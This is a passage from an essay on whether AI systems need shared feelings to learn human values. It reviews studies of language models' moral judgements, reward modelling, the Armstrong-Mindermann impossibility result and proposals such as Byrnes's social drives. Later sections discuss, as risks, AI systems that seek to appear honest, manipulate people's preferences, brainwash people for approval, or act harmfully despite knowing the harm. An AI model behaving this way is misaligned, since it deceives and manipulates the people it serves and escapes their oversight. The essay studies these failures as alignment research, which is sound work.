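| Helping a man in a wheelchair "cross" a busy intersection becomes "into" one | 3.32 to 1.76 | 3.76 to 3.60 |

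The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, while GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.42. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, came closer to people, at 1.18.

McDowell's followers predicted baffling mistakes on new cases, and condemning a shave almost as harshly as a humiliation is baffling. But the failure seems to come more from poor reading than from a lack of feeling. You don't need to have suffered to notice the difference between "rightfully" and "wrongfully". Some of the people probably read carelessly too, since on average they approved of helping a man in a wheelchair into traffic. Their average ratings for the altered scenarios also covered a narrower range, which tends to lower correlations.

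These models are now old, and Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that larger models make fewer mistakes with negations and opposites. But *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that as developers' models became larger and more capable, their moral judgements moved further from those of a human sample. If that result holds up, it counts against the prediction that more training brings a model closer to human judgement. The samples were small, though, and developers may have caused some of the divergence deliberately. For example, they train models to be honest, which may explain why the models gave less weight to loyalty when it conflicted with honesty.

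### Saying no to both questions

Models can also change their verdict on a case when only the wording of the question changes. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 with people on realistic dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more than people did, and most of them also leaned towards answering "no", a bias that people didn't show. Such a model may answer "no" both when a nurse asks whether she should report a colleague and when she asks whether she should keep quiet, so its two answers contradict each other. The researchers found this bias again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

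Chatbot training is a likelier cause of these biases than a lack of feeling. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, while the version trained only to predict text and another trained on data from psychology experiments did not. None of the three had a body or any more experience of guilt than the others.

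In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that even changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral choices. If an experiment uses only one form of each question, researchers may therefore mistake an effect of formatting for a moral view, whether or not the model agrees with people.

### Whose judgement should a model match?

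People in different societies judge differently, so a model may match one group's average and misjudge another's. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Aliah Zewail and colleagues that used survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The researchers asked several models to estimate how an average person in each country would answer. The models overestimated the strength of people's moral concerns in Western countries such as Australia and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Asking in local languages didn't remove these errors.

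This is a failure to learn human values, but giving the models bodies probably wouldn't fix it, since Moroccans and Australians have much the same bodies. The models probably learned from less text about some societies, and Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, suspects that the training that makes them suitable as chatbots also contributes. People with ordinary feelings make similar mistakes, as when liberals and conservatives misjudge each other's values.

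The language of a prompt can affect a model's moral judgements even when the prompt doesn't ask about a particular country. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) cites a study in which models categorised the same acts of helping differently depending on which of ten languages the prompt used. "Cruel" has no exact equivalent in some languages, so a model might apply the English word well and still confuse it with the closest word in another language.

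### The right verdict for the wrong reasons

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, studied the motives that people and language models attribute to someone whose character they are judging. People and five models read about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They rated the doctor's moral character and possible motives on six-point scales. The models' average character ratings for the four versions correlated with people's at 0.90 or more in the main comparison.

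The models matched people less well on motives. When the doctor reported the fraud, people rated the doctor's character and sense of duty higher, but not the doctor's wish to help others. Their ratings of the doctor's hostility towards colleagues also rose by 0.66 points. Every model rated the wish to help higher when the doctor reported the fraud, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points, and none showed as large a rise in hostility as people did. Llama 3.1 8B gave almost the same character rating to a doctor who stayed silent and one who went to the newspapers (4.09 and 4.08), although its overall correlation with people was 0.92. A correlation based on only four averages can easily be high despite such a mismatch.

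Nobody knows the fictional doctor's real motives, so the models weren't wrong about them. But whether an act is cruel depends a great deal on its motive, so a model that tends to assume good intentions might agree with people about most harmful acts and still miss the spite in a practical joke.

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed ways to look beyond verdicts. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. They identify three difficulties:

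- A model may imitate moral reasoning it has seen in training, which they call the facsimile problem.
- Many considerations can affect a case, and a competent judge has to ignore the irrelevant ones.
- People across the world disagree, so a model that serves all of them can't simply learn one correct list of answers.

One recommendation is to combine adversarial tests, which try to expose imitation, with tests that look for positive evidence of competence. For instance, a surgeon who removes a leg to save a patient does something that sounds like mutilation. A model that only matches descriptions to familiar verdicts might condemn the surgeon, while one that follows the reasons shouldn't. This case is too well known to be a good test, so researchers would have to invent less familiar ones.

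Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, used new scenarios of this sort. On standard moral vignettes, which usually make the important facts obvious, the models generally did better than people without training in philosophy. When the researchers buried the important facts among irrelevant details, several models did worse. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that recent reports exaggerate such failures. When leading models listed what a good analysis of a case should cover, they included 83 to 89% of the considerations on lists written by humans. This is good evidence that models know what is relevant, but weaker evidence that they would notice the same facts without being asked for a list.

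Asking a model for its reasons doesn't settle whether it has learned a moral concept. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models nearly always gave the kind of principled justification psychologists associate with the most mature moral reasoning, whatever the dilemma. Some models' justifications didn't fit their choices. People also make up reasons after the fact, but a model has been trained on so many good moral arguments that it can produce one for almost any verdict.

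### How to test the concept "cruel"

A better test would use cases that researchers write after the model's training and keep off the internet. Each case would have a second version that differs in one detail, as in Schröder's experiment, but without wording so odd that a reader might mistake it for a typo.

| Original case | Altered case | What the change tests |
|---|---|---|
| A dentist drills without anaesthetic because the clinic has run out | The dentist does it because the patient complained about waiting | Motive |
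| A guard leaves a prisoner in wet socks for ten minutes | The guard leaves the prisoner in them for two days | A dull discomfort that people rarely write about |
| A clerk steals a widow's savings without ever meeting her | The clerk visits her each week to watch her struggle | Cruelty as distinct from wrongness |
| The answers are labelled 1 and 2 | The answers are labelled A and B | Sensitivity to irrelevant wording |

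The third pair matters because "cruel" is a thick concept. A model that rated only how bad each act was could do well on most lists of cruel and kind acts, but it would have trouble with acts that are seriously wrong without being especially cruel.

Researchers should score the change within each pair as well as the ratings themselves. Suppose people rate the two dentists 2.4 and 6.1 for cruelty on a seven-point scale, and a model rates them 3.3 and 6.9. The model's ratings are too high, but they rise by 3.6 points, close to the human rise of 3.7. A constant offset like the one in the beauty ratings would therefore have little effect on the change score. A model that missed the motive would rate the two dentists almost the same, even if its ratings correlated well with people's across the whole list.

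The test also needs individual raters. Each person could judge 80 cases, and the model could see 40 of those judgements before predicting the rest. Its predictions would have to be more accurate than the average of the other raters' judgements. The raters should judge some cases twice, a few weeks apart, because we can't fairly expect a model to predict a person's judgements more accurately than that person repeats them.

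Finally, the researchers would test whether the reasons a model gives affect its verdicts. If a model calls the dentist cruel because of the motive, they could change the motive while keeping the pain the same, then change the pain while keeping the original motive. The verdict should change with the motive and not with the pain. Running the same test on people would show how often the reasons they give pass it.

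If a model did well on all of this, it would be hard to argue that only those who feel can apply the concept to new cases. If it did badly mainly on wet socks and similar discomforts, researchers could give the same cases to people born unable to feel pain, who underestimated the pain of accidents when the victim didn't cry out. If these people made mistakes similar to the model's, lack of experience would be a more likely explanation than poor reading.

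## Does knowing what people value lead a system to act on it?

A model could pass all of these tests and still be like the torturer who recognises cruelty but carries on. Value learning therefore requires both good judgement and actions guided by what the system learns about people's values.

### Learning from choices and from comparisons

Designers could instead write down what people value as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to everything the system might do, but they can easily leave something out. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions an AI agent that learned to play a boat-racing game and got a high score by crashing round in circles, without ever finishing the course. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) describes a hypothetical household robot that works out that the family pet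 is nutritious but not that the family loves it.

One common form of value learning is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the reward function from behaviour. Suppose a woman walks two miles to work every day although she could take the bus for a pound. The program looks for rewards that would make this sensible. She may like the exercise, or a pound may matter more to her than saving half an hour. Her behaviour after a pay rise would help distinguish between these explanations.

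People also make mistakes, so many of these programs assume that people usually, but not always, choose the better option. They make the probability of each choice proportional to the exponential of its value. This works for random mistakes but not for habitual ones. If a man wants to quit smoking but smokes twenty times a day, the program will calculate that he values smoking highly.

Chatbot developers mostly use a different method, fitting a reward model to people's comparisons of two responses. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If the reward model gives response A a score of a and response B a score of b, then:

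P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose a user writes that her father has just died. Response A offers sympathy, while response B goes straight to the rules on inheritance tax. If the reward model scores them 2 and 0.5, the formula predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. It is 0.20 if the person picks A. It rises to 1.70 if the person picks B, and training then moves the two scores closer together. If 82% of people chose A, the gap between the scores would settle at about 1.5.

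When there are only two options, this formula is the same as the rule about occasional mistakes, so it has the same weakness. If people regularly choose a flattering answer over an honest one, the reward model will score flattery higher, even if they sincerely say they want honesty.

### The kind nurse and the perverse nurse

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, without such assumptions, a program can't work out from behaviour alone both what people want and how well they pursue it. In their analysis, an observer sees only a person's actions, which come from a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's skills and biases.

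Suppose a nurse comforts a crying child when she could have walked away. At least three explanations fit.

| What the nurse wants | How she chooses | Reward for comforting | Reward for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child to feel better | Always takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| The child to keep crying | Always takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Nothing | Comforts children whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

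Two explanations fit the nurse's behavior equally well. In the first, she plans perfectly to achieve her goals. In the second, she has the opposite goals and is perfectly bad at achieving them, so she does exactly the same things. More observation wouldn't help a program choose between them, because the proof already assumes that the program knows what she would do in every possible situation. A machine that accepted the second explanation and tried to help her would make children cry, because it would conclude that she wanted them to.

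Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several theories fit the evidence, doesn't help either. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing all the rewards and making the planner choose the lowest reward takes only a few extra instructions, so the explanation that the nurse is perverse is about as simple as the explanation that the nurse is kind.

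They also argue, but don't prove, that the true explanation of a person's behaviour is more complicated than the silly ones because it has to specify every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true explanation would have to include the size of each effect, while the third nurse's explanation only has to list what she does.

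Opposite goals can also produce the same action in more ordinary situations. In another of their examples, Alice has an excellent poker hand and calls when Bob bets confidently. She may want money and have calculated that Bob's hand is probably worse. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. Examining Alice's brain might show which explanation is right, by revealing whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But researchers would first have to know which brain activity represented the cards and which represented Bob. This is the grounding problem again, but here the observer has to solve it for a human brain.

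### Where people get the missing assumptions

People can't see each other's reward functions either, yet they often agree about what someone wants and when they are being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" that they don't learn from observation.

Shared feeling could supply some of these assumptions. When a man snatches his hand away from a hot pan, you don't consider that he might want to be burned and be bad at getting what he wants, because you know that burns hurt and assume that his do too. This may be the best argument that value learning needs a shared physiology, because here feeling supplies an assumption that no amount of observation could.

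But people with much the same bodies differ in their assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. They seem to have differed in concepts such as what counts as a mistake. Even with the hot pan, the observer may not need to have felt pain, since people born unable to feel it can usually judge from a description how much something hurts.

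Text can pass on many of these assumptions, because people write about what actions mean as well as what happened. The smoker may write that he hates himself for smoking, and his wife may write that he has been trying to stop for years. The proof still applies, because writing is also behaviour, and a perverse enough man would write the opposite of what he wanted. Learning what people want from their writing therefore requires assuming that they mostly mean what they write. A language model can predict the next word without this assumption, but developers who trust its answer about what the smoker wants are making it. The assumption is modest, and children probably make it too when they learn to talk.

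### Understanding values and caring about them

In an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, someone wishes to a genie for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the genie grants the wish in a way that kills her. The wish left out most of what the person wanted. Yudkowsky argued that human values are too complex to fit into a simple wish.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made part of this problem look easier. People could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good, and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. Barnett considered this more useful than understanding alone, since a system that understood values might still lie about them or say nothing. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. But he thought MIRI researchers had expected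 even a usable description of those values to be hard to get, and that they should now be more optimistic.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting human values into its preferences, and that the complexity of those values made this harder because there was more to put in. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would help if the machine could work but would not bring it any closer to working.

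The comparison is a little unfair to Barnett, because checking whether a system has the right preferences requires some way of telling good outcomes from bad. Another critic objected that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. A defender of Barnett's view answered that a stranger on the phone would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model inside the system could use all the information the system had.

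A better objection is that greater understanding makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. A model that understands honesty also understands what people will mistake for honesty. If developers reward it for high ratings, it could earn them by aiming to be honest or by aiming to seem honest, so its understanding of honesty doesn't determine which goal it will adopt.

Others in the discussion asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 was only predicting human preferences and had none of its own. The later finding that emotion vectors can change which activities Claude chooses makes that question harder to dismiss. Vojta Kovarik, another participant, accepted that current models care about people's preferences, but thought the difficulty was making powerful systems care robustly, so that they don't pursue approval instead or go wrong when they pursue their goals much harder.

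Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system aiming to satisfy people's preferences may find it easier to change them. It might show people manipulative adverts, see them buy the product and conclude that they wanted it. Even if the system assigned this conclusion a low probability, it could still expect to gain by giving people wants that were very easy to satisfy. If people were bad at getting what they wanted, it would also have a reason to take decisions away from them.

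There is now more direct evidence of a gap between what models say and what they do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that an Anthropic model often took a harmful action in simulated replays of a security incident, even where it said, when asked separately, that the action would harm real people. They found similar inconsistencies in most of the other models they tested, and suggest that training models to behave well may carry over less reliably to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Teaching such a model more about harm probably wouldn't help much, since it can already give the right answer.

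*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* gives a reason to expect a smaller gap between knowing what people value and acting on it. It proposes that people constantly simulate each other's reactions in order to get along, and that this gives them a weak drive to do what others would like. An AI system that became better at simulating people might therefore come to care about them. But con artists are good at simulating their victims, and psychopaths usually know right from wrong. The hypothesis also relies on the observation that pleasing people, even strangers, feels good, and a model might simulate people very well without having that feeling.

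### Starting from what mammals want

Shared affect might improve a machine's first guesses about what people want, and it might also give the machine a motive to act on those guesses.

Sarma and Hay focus mainly on the guesses. They divide human values into three parts: values shared with other mammals, the effects of human intelligence, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they use Panksepp's seven systems. A value-learning machine would start with a rough model of human values based on these systems and refine it by watching people. If the household robot assumed at the start that mammals form attachments and grieve when they lose them, it might guess after very few examples why a family feeds a cat that it never eats. Learning quickly matters because a robot that acts while it is learning can do harm.

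Sarma and Hay also hope that a shared mammalian basis for human values would help a machine reconcile people who want different things. If one friend wants Indian food because it is spicy and the other wants Italian food because of the noodles, both may be happy with Thai food, which offers spice and noodles. They suggest that some conflicts between cultures could have similar solutions. Some probably do, but two peoples who each want sole control of the same holy site may want it for the same reasons, and knowing those reasons may not reveal a compromise.

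This approach means choosing some of the missing assumptions for the machine. It doesn't require feeling, because designers could write "people get attached to their pets" into a program that never gets attached to anything. A language model has already read a great deal about cats, so it would gain less from this head start than a system would have in 2016. The assumptions might also be wrong, since Barrett and others dispute whether Panksepp's systems correspond to emotions such as fear. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), a follow-up to Sarma and Hay's article, acknowledges major controversies in the underlying science.

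Sarma and Hay sometimes go further and describe a machine with mammalian motives of its own. This raises the question of which motives to include, because one of Panksepp's seven systems is RAGE. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) suggests that researchers could work out what the human brain rewards, then build the useful parts into AI systems and leave out others, such as aggression and power-seeking.

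### Sympathy and approval

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, develops a detailed proposal of this selective kind. It concerns a hypothetical future AI that learns much as the brain does, rather than today's language models. This AI would learn by reinforcement, and its programmers could choose the reward function. Homeostatic reinforcement learning bases rewards on the agent's own bodily needs, whereas Byrnes wants to base some rewards on how other people feel. He thinks four kinds of reward strongly shape human social behaviour.

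| | Towards a friend | Towards an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| How the other person feels | Sympathy: it feels good when they are happy and bad when they suffer | Schadenfreude: it feels good when they suffer |
| What the other person feels about you | Approval: it feels good when they like or admire you | Provocation: it feels good to upset them |

Byrnes would include sympathy and approval and leave out the other two. He wouldn't rely on sympathy alone, because a machine that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. He thinks the desire for approval develops in people into pride in being honest and helpful and in respecting what others want, and he hopes something similar would restrain the machine.

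He also describes how this could fail. People seem to recognise others as deserving sympathy partly from cues such as faces, voices and soft touch. A machine that used different cues might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or spend its resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People also tend to stop empathising when it becomes unpleasant, and a machine with similar drives might learn to do the same.

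The desire for approval might stop working once the machine became much more powerful than people. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent machine might know that nobody would ever catch it. If it still wanted admiration, it might find brainwashing people easier than deserving their praise. Byrnes replies that people also care how they would look to someone who can't be manipulated, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. A machine might likewise take pride in its honesty when nobody was watching. He isn't sure that this pride would last without occasional real approval and a real risk of being caught.

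The proposal doesn't require a biological body. Byrnes warns against copying human instincts wholesale, partly because a machine wouldn't grow up in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, so the same drives might lead it to behave differently. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* goes further, arguing that an AI's motives needn't be especially human-like as long as they lead to safe behaviour in every dangerous situation it actually meets. It acknowledges that a machine with long-term goals might still look for ways round its own principles.

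### Cruel animals and suffering machines

One objection to relying on shared affect is that people share it and are still often cruel. Roman crowds had human bodies and loved their children, yet they enjoyed watching executions. If a complete human physiology doesn't prevent cruelty, we can't expect an artificial approximation of it to.

Feeling may still make a difference, despite the objection. People with little sympathy, such as psychopaths, do more than their share of harm, so sympathy probably prevents much cruelty. But people often feel sympathy only for those on their own side, and a machine would need to feel it for everyone.

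Byrnes and others can reply that they would leave out the drives behind cruelty. But it isn't clear that these drives can be cleanly separated from the ones behind kindness. A girl who sees someone hurt her little brother may want to hurt that person back because she loves her brother. A machine with strong sympathy and no schadenfreude might still be ruthless towards anyone who threatened the people it cared about.

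The other objection is that if a machine really felt bad when people suffered, its designers would have made something that could suffer. They would presumably want to test it thoroughly before trusting it, which could mean putting thousands of copies through scenes of disaster. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's post remarks that anyone who believes current AI systems have real preferences should also worry about whether those systems matter morally.

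Designers could try to avoid the problem by making sure that the states only function like feelings and that the machine feels nothing. Byrnes's rewards might well work in such a machine. But anyone who thinks a machine has to feel something in order to care can't use this approach.

A designer might instead try to build a machine whose feelings ranged only from good to better. Armstrong and Mindermann note that adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so the machine could in principle learn the same things from rewards that were all positive. But it might not feel any better. People who expected a large bonus and got a small one are often miserable, even though the small bonus is still a reward.
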